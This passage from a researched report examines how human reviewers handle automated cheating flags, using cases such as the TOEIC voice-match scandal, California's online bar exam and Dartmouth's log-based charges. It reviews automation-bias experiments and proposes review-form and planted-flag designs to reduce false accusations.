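If proctors behaved like the Maryland judges, they would resist flags that were too severe, which would protect test takers who were falsely accused. If they behaved like the Kentucky judges, only some test takers would get this protection. The differences between nationalities in the Duolingo experiment resemble the Kentucky findings more closely, though their cause is unknown.

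In Allegheny County, there was no sign that the tool made racial differences worse. After its introduction, investigations of the highest-risk cases became more common for both Black and white children, rising slightly more for white children. But this comparison covers only cases that deserved the mandatory label, so it can't show whether workers were equally quick to question a wrong label for both groups.

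Selective adherence doesn't explain everything that looks like automation bias either. In the Munich experiment, most increases in suspicion were for arteries that the same radiologist had confidently judged normal when she read the scan without the software, so the markings were changing her mind rather than confirming an existing doubt.

### What separates these results, and where exam review fits

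People need independent information to catch a machine's error, but having it isn't enough. The pilots had five other indicators and didn't let them change the decision. The call workers, by contrast, routinely used the allegation and the county's records. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

Proctors fall between these cases. They can watch the complete recording, but a clean recording can't rule out copying. The pilots, by contrast, had other indicators that measured the engine itself and could show that nothing was burning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to check independently. Copy-typing flags are among the hardest kinds of advice for a reviewer to check.

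Forming a judgement before seeing the advice probably helps too. In Stockholm, the two radiologists could compare the AI's flag with their own readings, and in Allegheny County the tool could produce a score only after someone had reported a child. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises trainees to finish their own reading before they open the AI's output. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies changed only the order of judgement and advice. The most experienced radiologists in Munich also held firm even though they saw the software's markings first. Exam proctors also see the flag first, but few will know as much about what makes the detector err as the Munich specialists knew about their software.

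The size of the error has a less consistent effect. Call workers were more likely to overrule badly miscalculated scores, and the small errors in the Milan study misled even specialists fairly often. But a false fire warning, which is a large error, misled nearly every pilot. Large errors are easier to catch only for people who compare the advice with something else. A false copy-typing flag is wrong about the whole accusation, but it looks like a small error to the proctor because no reading on her screen conflicts with it.

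Feedback may explain why experience helped radiologists but not passport officers. A radiologist who recalls a woman for more tests can usually learn from the results whether the recall was justified. A passport officer who accepts an impostor will probably never find out. Feedback about false alarms also affects how people treat a warning system. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less with a traffic alert as it produced more false alerts. The false alerts may have made them more sceptical of every alert without making them better at recognising the false ones.

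Proctors are more like passport officers than radiologists because they seldom learn whether their decisions were right, except through calibration results. A proctor with five years' experience may therefore be faster and more confident than a new colleague but no better at rejecting a false copy-typing flag.

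## What happened when real exam flags were reviewed

In the Duolingo experiment, the researchers knew that every planted flag was wrong, and no test taker suffered if a proctor upheld one. In ordinary exam reviews, reviewers don't know who cheated, and their mistakes can harm test takers. In four such cases between 2014 and 2025, some of the people accused lost a visa or came close to losing a career.

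### Voice matches in the British TOEIC cases

In February 2014, the BBC programme *Panorama* showed footage of organised fraud at two British centres for the TOEIC, an English test then accepted for student visas. Stand-ins took the speaking test for candidates, and invigilators read out the answers to the multiple-choice parts. ETS, which owns the test, used voice-recognition software to search its recordings for the same voice under more than one name. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reported in *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) that the software flagged 58,464 of the 66,471 tests taken since 2011, or 88%.

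Two trained listeners then checked each match independently and rejected it if there was any doubt. They upheld 58% of the matches and rejected the rest, so they were clearly not just approving whatever the software flagged. They could also check a match by listening, which a Duolingo proctor can't do with typing rhythm. The workload was so large that ETS had to add about 70 people to the 19 who had checked voices on its TOEFL exam. The new listeners attended a training event and worked with an experienced colleague. ETS ran no pilot for the TOEIC and had no control group, such as recordings from candidates known to be honest. Nobody measured how often the listeners upheld a false match.

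A rejected match rarely cleared the candidate. ETS looked at the overall pattern at each test centre and reclassified some results to fit it. It declared 33,663 UK tests "invalid" and 22,476 "questionable", and cleared only 2,222. A result could be questionable just because many others at the same centre were invalid. People with questionable results kept their current visas but had to take another test and attend an interview to extend them.

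The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, revoked the visas of people with invalid results wherever it could identify them. For two years it did not ask any expert whether the voice evidence was reliable. Five officials visited ETS and listened to a few recordings, but none of them had expertise in the technology.

Two experts later reached very different estimates. In 2015, one working for the National Union of Students suggested that the software could misjudge 1% to 20% of recordings and human listeners up to 30%, and that up to 2,000 people might have been misclassified. Multiplying the two highest error rates by the number of invalid tests gives about the same total (20% × 30% × 33,663 ≈ 2,020). This calculation assumes that the listeners' mistakes were independent of the software's. The number could be higher if poor recordings misled both, or if the listeners were readier to hear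 a single voice because the software had reported one. The expert said that half of the few recordings he heard were not good enough for voice recognition.

The Home Office's expert estimated in 2016 that far fewer than 1% of the people with invalid results were innocent. He started from a 2% error rate in a TOEFL pilot and argued that the listeners must have removed most of these errors, since they had rejected 42% of the matches. The rejection rate alone doesn't support this, because listeners who rejected 42% of correct and false matches alike would have left the error rate at 2%. To bring it below 1%, they had to reject at least 71% of the false matches. Duolingo's proctors reached that rate with planted flags only under the revised guidelines. The expert also pointed out that the listeners used strict criteria and could hear features of speech that the software ignored. These are better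 reasons to think they caught errors, but neither expert knew how accurate the listeners were.

Test scores provide separate evidence that cheating was widespread. About 92% of the invalid speaking tests had scores typical of fluent speakers, as expected if hired stand-ins took them, whereas the scores of cleared candidates followed an ordinary bell curve. But honest candidates can be fluent too, and ETS cleared only 93 people with the very highest scores, fewer than results on similar tests would suggest. In addition, 100 people with invalid results scored below the level required for study in the UK, which is lower than one would expect from a professional stand-in.

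Careful listening couldn't catch every kind of error either. Some students who obtained their recordings heard a stranger's voice. Either a stand-in could have taken the test, or someone could have attached the wrong file to the student's name. The files lacked their original time, date and location stamps, so experts could not cross-check them. A listener who correctly heard a different voice could therefore still be wrong about whether the student had cheated.

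By March 2019, people with invalid results had won 2,664 appeals. Most had to appeal on human rights grounds, so winning did not necessarily mean that a judge thought them innocent. The Home Office analysed the reasons for only its first 385 losses, which included appeals by people with questionable results as well as invalid ones. In 17% of these the person was proven innocent, and in another 57% cheating was not proven. About 2,500 people who had taken the test had been forced to leave the country, although not always because of their result. In court in 2017, the Home Office's representatives conceded that neither ETS's assessment nor the expert evidence could prove on its own that a particular person had cheated.

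The National Audit Office concluded that there was large-scale cheating but could not say how many innocent people had been accused. Its head, Amyas Morse, said the Home Office should have protected those people as vigorously as it pursued the cheats.

### California's remote bar exam

The State Bar of California held its first online bar exam in October 2020, and ExamSoft's software analysed the recordings afterwards. The State Bar told a committee that 3,190 of the 8,920 online candidates (nearly 36%) had flagged videos, according to the ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review*. Bloomberg Tax's *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating* reports that the reasons for flags included food, phones and looking off-screen.

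Four days before the exam, Cantil-Sakauye (2020), the state's chief justice, assured law school deans that people, not software, would judge the candidates. She attached a September letter in which the State Bar said any flag would go through at least four independent layers of human review, two by proctors at ExamSoft's partner companies and two or more by its own reviewers. In Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021), ExamSoft's chief executive claimed that a human always reviewed the recording "blindly", without knowing what the AI had found. If so, the flag could not influence the first person who watched, whereas at Duolingo it can.

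State Bar staff reviewed the flagged videos and sent 432 candidates a formal notice of a possible violation. Managers then rewatched those candidates' videos and upheld a notice only if they found "clear and convincing evidence". By 8 January 2021 they had upheld 47 notices, and six were pending, according to the ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*. The State Bar had upheld about 11% of the notices and 1.5% of the original flags.

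Erin Joyce, a lawyer who represented some of the candidates, disputes part of this account. She told the ABA Journal that no human had looked at the flagged files before the notices went out. The numbers are inconclusive. Either people or software had already removed 86% of the flagged candidates from the list, but the managers still dropped almost nine in ten notices, a high share if trained staff had watched the same videos shortly before.

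The 1.5% isn't a reliable measure of the software's precision, though the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, comes close to treating it as one when it calls nearly all of ExamSoft's flags false. Some cleared flags may have been correct. A candidate whose eyes left the camera's view might have been thinking, or might have been reading notes that the camera didn't show, and in both cases the managers would lack clear and convincing evidence. An upheld flag doesn't always mean cheating, either. According to Bloomberg Tax's *California Bar Exam Pass Rate Spikes in First-Ever Online Test* (2021), the 47 cases included people who had food or drink in the exam area.

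Some flags were plainly wrong. Joyce described a Hispanic client whom the software had judged "not present" during exams he completed, and whom the State Bar later cleared. Candidates could reply to a notice in writing, but they had little evidence to use. Bloomberg Law's *Ninety Percent of Suspected Cheaters Cleared by California Bar* (2020) describes a right to see the video only for people who had already received a sanction and could challenge it at a hearing. People accused of having notes had no right to a hearing.

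Other states used the same company's software and accused far fewer people. New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 candidates, and Texas sent fewer than 20 notices to its 1,116 candidates. California's rate of notices was about 19 times New York's rate of investigations, and its candidates are unlikely to have cheated 19 times as often. The head of a rival software company suggested that some states treated a glance off-screen as harmless while others sent a notice for it. The reviewers' rules therefore probably affected the number of accusations more than the candidates' behaviour did.

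No independent inquiry is known to have watched the recordings again, so nobody can say how many of the cleared candidates had cheated.

### Course-site logs at Dartmouth

At Dartmouth's medical school, administrators looked for cheating themselves. According to EFF, after one confirmed case of misconduct, the student conduct committee searched a year of log data from Canvas, the school's course materials website, for students who had opened lectures or other materials during closed-book exams. *Dartmouth medical school drops online cheating cases against students* (2021) reports that the school charged 17 students in March 2021.

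A log entry that places a student's account on a lecture page during an exam shows that a device requested the page, not that a person did, though it seems much more direct than a typing score. The school quickly dropped seven cases after at least two students argued that administrators had mistaken automatic Canvas activity for the students' own. In one of those cases, administrators accepted that "automated Canvas processes are likely to have created the data", according to IAPP's *Data mining questioned following remote cheating accusations*. They upheld the other ten charges, and some of those students faced expulsion or suspension.

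In June 2021 the dean dismissed these cases too and apologised. New Hampshire Public Radio quotes him as saying he acted on a further review and new information from the company that provides Canvas. The Dartmouth's *Geisel dismisses academic honor code charges against 17 students accused of cheating* (2021) describes months of earlier criticism from students, professors and technology experts.

Dartmouth is the clearest failure of review among the four cases, because the institution itself withdrew every charge. Its reviewers had upheld 10 of the 17 charges, about the same share as the TOEIC listeners. The withdrawal shows that the logs could not establish cheating, though it doesn't prove that all 17 students were honest.

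The committee had several chances to notice this earlier. EFF points out that many log entries were for material irrelevant to the exam, which is hard to explain if students were looking up answers. Canvas's documentation warns against using the data "in isolation" for high-stakes analysis of individual users. Once administrators accepted that automatic processes explained some of the records, they had reason to doubt the rest, which came from the same system.

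### AI-writing reports at Australian Catholic University

Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, added a detector for AI-written text in 2023. The detector highlights the passages it classifies as AI-written and gives their share of the whole text. Unlike a plagiarism report, an AI report gives the lecturer no source to compare with the student's words.

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes a paramedic student at Australian Catholic University whose essay came back with 84% of it highlighted as AI-written. When he asked for further evidence, the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting. Staff also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories to show that they had written their own work, a practice the university says it has ended.

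Internal documents seen by the Australian broadcaster ABC recorded nearly 6,000 referrals for misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, said these figures were substantially overstated. She said that the university dismissed around a quarter of all referrals and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90 of every 100 referrals concerned AI, the other 10 could make up half of the confirmed breaches only if there were at most 20 confirmed breaches. With 25 referrals dismissed, at least 55 would have ended in some other way. Either the 90% is too high, as Broadley suggests, or many cases were still open or ended in some lesser finding. No one has published how many flagged essays lecturers chose not to refer, so the share of flags they upheld is unknown.

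Broadley also said that the university immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence, but emails and documents obtained by ABC indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. Both could be partly true if staff opened cases because of the report and dropped them when they found nothing else. A dismissal could still come too late to help. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and her transcript said "results withheld" while she applied for jobs. She believes this partly explains why she wasn't offered a graduate position.

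ACU switched off the detector in March 2025. Its staff notice, *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025), tells lecturers who suspect AI use to supply other evidence. Duolingo set a similar requirement for its proctors that month.

The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* puts the detector's false-positive rate at 0.7% of documents, measured on 800,000 papers from before 2019. At that rate, 100,000 honestly written assignments would produce 700 false flags. Some students may face a higher risk. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, cite a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. They also cite a 2026 comparison of four detectors that found few false positives. Newer tools may therefore be better, although that comparison used only 160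 documents.

Reviewers don't always trust the tool behind an allegation. The University of Melbourne's student union, UMSU, describes a hearing where a student had to explain why their writing might look AI-generated, and a panel member then conceded that the technology was unreliable. The university dropped the allegation the following week.

By 2026, AI use had become so common that even a correct flag may be weak evidence of misconduct. Turnitin reported that 53.6% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 used some AI (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*), though this figure depends on Turnitin's own software. Because some courses allow AI for certain tasks, a lecturer has to decide both whether the student used AI and whether the assignment permitted it, and the detector can't help with the second question.

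### Flags that nobody reviewed

Somebody looked at the evidence in each of these cases, but when software sends its flags to course instructors, often nobody does. ProctorU, an American proctoring company, announced in May 2021 that it would stop selling exams monitored by AI alone. In the announcement, quoted by EFF, the company gave as one reason its finding that only about 10% of faculty members reviewed the video when the software flagged a student. An audit at the University of Iowa found that 14% of faculty members analysed the results they received from Proctorio, a competing system.

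Neither figure measures how many unreviewed flags led to a penalty, so the figures don't establish EFF's inference that instructors were punishing students on the basis of automated flags, perhaps in most cases. An instructor who never opens the video may also never act on the flag, which would spare honest students but let cheating go undetected. ProctorU had a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells supervision by human proctors, which costs more.

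The low percentages are still a serious problem for companies that defend their software by pointing to human review. Proctorio told US senators that its software makes no decisions about cheating because exam administrators have "the ability and obligation" to analyse the data themselves, but this protects students only if administrators review the data. EFF also doubts that more review by the companies would solve the problem, because instructors might then trust the companies' verdicts and check even less.

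### What the rates can't reveal

As with Duolingo's plagiarism flags, very different reviews can produce the same share of upheld flags. The table gives some combinations that fit the TOEIC and California figures.

| Exam | Flags that are correct | Correct flags upheld | False flags upheld | All flags upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOEIC, listeners always right | 58% | 100% | 0% | 58% |
| TOEIC, very accurate software and cautious listeners | 98% | 59% | 20% | 58% |
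| TOEIC, poor software and trusting listeners | 40% | 85% | 40% | 58% |
| California, reviewers always right | 1.5% | 100% | 0% | 1.5% |
| California, lenient reviewers | 10% | 15% | 0% | 1.5% |

The second row is close to what the Home Office's expert believed. With those figures, the listeners would have rejected about 23,500 correct matches and about 900 false ones. In the third row, about two in five of the upheld matches would be wrong. The unusual test scores make an error that large unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller one. For California, the lenient reviewers in the last row would have cleared about 270 cheats, who could then become lawyers if they passed, and the public figures would be the same.

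Evidence about a whole group can be strong without identifying anyone in it. In spring 2026, an economics professor at Brown University concluded that at least 50 of his students had used AI on a take-home midterm. The 59 students who finished the course had averaged 95.7 on the midterm but 48.8 on a supervised final. Topaz and Bahl found almost no relationship between individual students' two scores (a correlation of 0.06). This could mean that many of the midterm answers were not the students' own, or that the final tested very different material. They conclude that no one can tell from the scores which students, if any, used AI. ETS similarly risked misjudging individuals when it let the pattern at a test centre affect the verdict on each person who had taken the test there.

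EFF wants proctoring companies to publish how many recordings people review and how many flags they dismiss at each stage. These figures would show when flags go unreviewed. To check whether reviewers decide correctly, an institution also needs sessions where it already knows the correct decision, as Duolingo had with its planted flags.

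## Changing the instructions and the review screen

A company can rewrite its instructions or redesign its review screen much faster than it can build a better detector. Requiring corroborating evidence is the only such change with a published test on exam proctors. Researchers have tested early judgement, explanations, confidence scores, training and accountability on other people, mostly volunteers with little at stake. Nobody appears to have measured whether proctors reject more false flags when the screen shows two separate questions, or when a second reviewer decides without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

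### Requiring corroborating evidence

Under Duolingo's revised guidelines, proctors must not apply the flag when the recording shows nothing suspicious. A proctor who is only reminded to be careful can watch attentively, find nothing, and still uphold the flag because she thinks the detector is usually right. With the revised guidelines, she only has to look for evidence she can point to, instead of estimating how likely it is that the test taker copied.

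This may explain why the revision worked when a general warning hadn't. Belzak and colleagues say normal procedure is for proctors to treat a flag as a preliminary alert. Ortmann Lee says this was one of two points the revision emphasised, but the published text of the revision doesn't mention it. If proctors already had this warning in the winter, as seems likely, they upheld half of the planted flags despite it.

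Warnings didn't stop the students in the flight simulator or the volunteers who matched faces from following wrong advice either.

A named standard is also easier to enforce than an instruction to be careful, because a manager can open the recording at the moment the proctor cited and check whether it shows a phone.

The revised guidelines still accept irregular eye movements as evidence of cheating, though honest people often make them while thinking. A stricter rule could require the proctor to give the time of the movement and say how it differs from the rest of the session, but this rule is untested.

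After the revision, proctors rejected 71% of planted flags, up from 50%. They also rejected more genuine flags, though that increase was smaller, so the revision probably let some cheats through. How much extra time the revision required is unknown.

### Judging the recording before seeing the flag

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. In one forcing design, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise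 their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

When the AI was wrong, participants chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People with no AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

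Overall accuracy was about the same with the ordinary designs (56%) and the forcing ones (57%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the suggestion was right. That would be a good tradeoff for a company that considers a false accusation worse than a missed cheat. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people answer first over a simple delay.

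Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to exam review in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI that was wrong about one of them. Of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were correct about that defendant, compared with 37% of those who saw the assessment first. Seeing it first helped when the AI was right. In that group, 63% judged both of the other defendants correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged before seeing it.

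The advantage of judging first mostly disappeared once participants saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change their own. Their accuracy fell from 66% to 43%, which was no longer significantly better than the other group's 34%. Only 10 of the 74 adopted the AI's verdict, but another 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. A proctor might waver in the same way and pass the case to a colleague instead of rejecting the flag.

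Agudo and colleagues ran a second experiment with 260 people and clearer cases. When the witness statements pointed to innocence but the AI gave a high probability of guilt, people who had already seen the AI's assessment rated the defendant's guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for those who had not yet seen it.

Professionals may be less willing to change a first judgement. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eight had to make a provisional diagnosis before they saw the AI's flags, and then changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They agreed with 65% of the AI's flags, compared with 71% among the 11 radiologists who saw the flags immediately.

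Judging first had a small effect on mistakes. For findings that experts usually agree on, radiologists who judged first reported 36% of the absent findings when the AI was wrong, compared with 41% in the other group. When the AI was right, their accuracy was 94%, compared with 96%. With so few radiologists, chance could explain differences of this size. Reviews averaged about 190 seconds in both groups, so the additional step didn't measurably slow them down. But the radiologists who judged first found the AI useful for only 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, and rated it much lower for speeding up their work.

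If proctors behave like these radiologists, judging first would protect honest test takers but leave some of the detector's measurements unused. This matters less under Duolingo's revised guidelines, because a proctor who finds nothing in the video has to reject the flag anyway.

Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, particularly among people with a low "need for cognition", who don't much enjoy demanding thought. In the experiment with meals, the forcing designs helped both groups identify the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 percentage points among people with a high need for cognition and 17 among those with a low need. However, only the first group became significantly better at the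 complete task, which included choosing the best replacement.

Ortmann Lee wants reviewers to slow down deliberately when a decision can affect someone's livelihood, and recommends building pauses into the process. Duolingo sets an expected time for each review. If it added a step without raising that time, proctors would have a reason to rush through the new step.

### Explanations and confidence scores

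In experiments, explanations often make people more willing to accept advice whether or not it is right, although a proctor who knows why the detector raised a flag could, in principle, recognise a bad reason and reject it.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to decide whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and to answer questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the recommendation.

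On the beer reviews, people were 89% accurate when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when it also explained its choice. The results were similar because the explanations helped when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and law questions, led to more mistakes when it was wrong.

Another version added the best evidence against the recommendation whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with doubtful recommendations less often, although their overall accuracy didn't improve. A false cheating flag could also have a high confidence score, and a screen designed this way would then not show the evidence against it.

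These experiments can't isolate the effect of confidence scores, because every group with an AI saw the scores. Buçinca and colleagues did compare an explanation with and without a warning that the AI was unsure, and found no significant difference. A low score might still reassure a proctor who already doubts the flag, as it may have for the British mammogram readers. But a high score on a false alarm could make the flag harder to reject, and a score adds nothing to the evidence in the recording.

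Links to evidence that people can check have worked better. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a chatbot that was sometimes wrong.

| What came with the chatbot's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average time when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
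| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 63 seconds |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% | 83 seconds |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 86 seconds |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which helps explain why participants accepted wrong answers so readily. Links without an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, although people opened them only about a quarter of the time. Adding an explanation cancelled most of this benefit.

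*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations. The explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 70% to 75%, but people overruled wrong advice about as often with them (38%) as without them (40%). When the AI instead gave separate advice for each type of data, people were less likely to overrule its mistakes. A company should therefore be cautious about listing the results from its gaze, sound and typing detectors side by side.

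Explanations can help when they make a mistake easy to see. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested them on people finding the shortest path through a network or correcting spelling and grammar. Full explanations reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than partial explanations meant to make people think did. Similarly, in five experiments cited in *AI Watchdog*, with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone.

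A proctor can't check a statement such as "unusually regular pauses" by watching the video, so adding one to a copy-typing flag would probably make the flag more convincing but no easier to judge. A more useful screen might replay the keystrokes in time with the second camera's footage, so she could see where the test taker looks during each pause. Duolingo already records both, but this idea is also untested.

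### Asking two questions instead of one

Duolingo split the question on its headphone screen because the software can correctly detect a device, such as a hearing aid, that doesn't violate the rules. The old combined question corrupted the data for the detector and may also have misled proctors. When a proctor saw that the software was right about the object, the screen presented this as a reason to flag the session. With two questions, a proctor can confirm the detection and still clear the test taker.

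Ortmann Lee reports no measurements of how this change affected decisions. The change requires proctors to answer one more question for each alert, and they should miss little additional cheating unless they start excusing real violations.

The questions are harder to separate for copy-typing because a proctor usually can't tell whether the typing model was right, whereas she can recognise a hearing aid. She needs a third option, "cannot tell", so that the company doesn't record a lack of visible evidence as a detector error. The distinction still matters when she does see copying, because a test taker who retypes a phrase from the question on the screen may not be breaking any rule.

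### A second reviewer

A second reviewer catches false alarms only if she doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a second proctor reviews every upheld flag without knowing the earlier decision, and the company penalises the test taker only if both uphold it. In the example with 10,000 sessions and 1% copy-typers, the revised guidelines leave 29 honest people with an upheld flag. If the second proctor is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, that number falls to 8. The number of copy-typers caught also falls, from 70 to 61, and the company needs about 98 more reviews. With 5% copy-typers, the company would spare about 20 honest people but miss about 45 copy-typers it would have caught with a single review.

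In practice, two proctors' errors are unlikely to be independent, because both see the same flag and the same ambiguous glance. A second opinion also helps less when most proctors share a suspicion. Under the original guidelines, proctors upheld 82% of planted flags on Chinese test takers. At that rate, two proctors deciding independently would both uphold a false flag 67% of the time.

If second reviewers receive only upheld flags, they'll soon realise what their colleagues decided. To hide the first decision, the company has to mix in flags that the first proctor rejected, which adds to the cost. Hiding the flag itself would make the second judgement even more independent.

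Shih and colleagues planned this kind of blind review to evaluate their gaze tool. Proctors would vote on suspicious moments without seeing the tool's chart. The review was meant to measure the tool's accuracy, not to decide real cases. They had not yet carried it out when they described the plan.

*Who Goes First?* suggests requiring a second radiologist's opinion when the first disagrees with the AI about a critical finding, much as call workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the tool. Such a rule makes sense when a missed problem is the greater danger. In exam review, it would make rejecting a flag more work than upholding one, which would encourage proctors to uphold false alarms. A company that wants to protect honest test takers should instead require a second opinion before it upholds a flag.

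An appeal can also lead to another review. *The Duolingo English Test Responsible AI Standards* (Burstein, 2025) lists an appeals process for suspected cheating among the company's fairness goals. But a test taker can appeal only after she has lost her score, and the review happens only if she asks for it.

### Training and accountability

Teaching people about bias in general has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals learned about common reasoning errors and then made fewer mistakes in written cases about bipolar disorder in children. In another study it cites, medical students trained in cognitive forcing strategies made as many diagnostic errors as before. Both studies concerned mistakes in people's own reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about mistakes that begin with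 software.

Training proctors with examples of the detector's failures may be more useful, because it could help them recognise false alarms, as the experienced radiologists in Munich seem to have done. Proctors could study recordings of volunteers who composed their own answers but still triggered the copy-typing detector. They would also need examples of correct flags, or they might learn to reject every flag. Belzak and colleagues recommend targeted training as one way to reduce the differences between nationalities, but they haven't tested it.

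The effect of accountability depends on how a company enforces it. Telling airline pilots they were accountable made no significant difference, but rewards and immediate feedback helped participants in Shaw and Nave's study reject a chatbot's wrong answers. A company can give its proctors such feedback only on sessions where it knows who cheated.

Holding people accountable for only one kind of mistake can increase the other, as the tennis officials' calls suggest. A proctor whose manager questions her only about missed cheats has a reason to uphold doubtful flags. The company should therefore count false accusations and missed cheats separately and hold proctors accountable for both.

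### A review form for a copy-typing flag

The form below is an untested example that combines required evidence, early judgement and separate questions. The company would also have to use it for some unflagged sessions, because otherwise proctors could infer from seeing the form that the detector had flagged the session.

1. The screen shows three one-minute clips of the test taker writing, each filmed by both cameras. If the session has a flag, one clip contains the flagged moment, but the proctor doesn't know which.
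2. She writes down any objects, eye movements or body movements that could matter, with the time of each. "Nothing unusual" is an acceptable answer.
3. She decides whether any clip shows the test taker copying from a text and chooses "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". The form saves this answer, and she can't change it later.
4. If there is a flag, the form now reveals it. She can watch the clips again and add observations, which the form marks as made after the flag appeared.
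5. She answers again whether the video shows copying. To answer "yes", she must cite either a visible source, such as a phone or notes, or a movement that differs from what she saw in the other clips. She can't cite typing rhythm.
6. If she answered "yes", a separate question asks whether the copying broke a rule.
7. The form lets her uphold the flag only if both final answers are "yes". If she can't tell whether the test taker copied, she rejects the flag, but the company doesn't count the detector as wrong.

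Suppose an honest test taker types steadily and often looks down at her hands. The proctor notes the same downward glances in all three clips and answers "no". The form then shows that the second clip was flagged. The proctor watches it again, finds nothing different from the others, and rejects the flag. If the proctor had seen only the flagged clip, she might have mistaken the glances for reading.

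Now suppose the second camera shows the edge of a phone beside the keyboard, and the test taker looks at it before each burst of typing. The proctor can uphold the flag even if she doesn't notice the phone until the form shows her the flagged moment. If the test taker was retyping part of the question from the screen, the proctor answers that he copied but didn't break a rule, and rejects the flag.

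Proctors using the form would miss some cheaters. Someone who reads from hidden notes throughout the exam will make the same eye movements in every clip, so comparing the clips won't reveal the cheating unless the notes are visible.

The form would also add about 18 hours of work per 10,000 sessions in the 1% example, if proctors spent three minutes on it for each of the 179 flagged sessions and for an equal number of unflagged ones. The company could then compare each proctor's answers before and after the flag appeared, and learn how often she changes her mind because of the flag alone.

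## Using planted flags as a regular check on reviewers

A company that rewrites its guidelines needs to know whether the change worked and whether the effect lasts. Duolingo planted flags during two short periods in 2025, so its results cover only those weeks. If a company plants a few flags every week, it can notice when reviewers start upholding more false alarms, perhaps after it introduces a new detector or during a busy admissions season. Nobody appears to have published results from permanent testing of exam proctors, but airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way.

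### Setting up the test

The company first needs sessions that it has strong reason to believe were honest. Certified sessions are plentiful and easy to obtain. Sessions from volunteers who compose their answers with a supervisor in the room are harder to obtain but leave less doubt. The best sessions would be those from volunteers that the detector flags by mistake, since these are real false alarms, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, a thousand volunteers would produce only about ten. A company could mix these with the certified sessions and compare the results. If reviewers uphold the real false alarms more often than the planted flags, the planted flags are too easy.

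The planted flag should look exactly like the detector's own and mark the sort of moment the detector picks out, such as a long, steady burst of typing. The recordings have to be recent, and each reviewer should see a session only once. Belzak and colleagues chose new sessions for their second study because the test's content had changed and proctors might have recognised the old ones.

Before planting a flag, the company should make the test taker's result final. It should store the reviewer's decision separately, so that it can't be used to withhold a score, suspend an account or train the detector. The company also needs a rule for when a reviewer finds real cheating. Two colleagues could watch the same session without the flag, and if both see cheating, the company could drop the session from the reviewer check. It is harder to decide whether to withdraw the score too, because the test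 taker came under renewed suspicion only through random selection. Duolingo avoided the problem by letting all scores stand.

Reviewers should record their reasons as well as their verdicts, so that the company can tell whether they misread a glance or upheld a flag without visible evidence. The company should also give reviewers some unflagged sessions for comparison.

Finally, the company should tell reviewers that it plants flags throughout the year and how it uses the results, but not which flags are planted.

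### How rare planted flags should be

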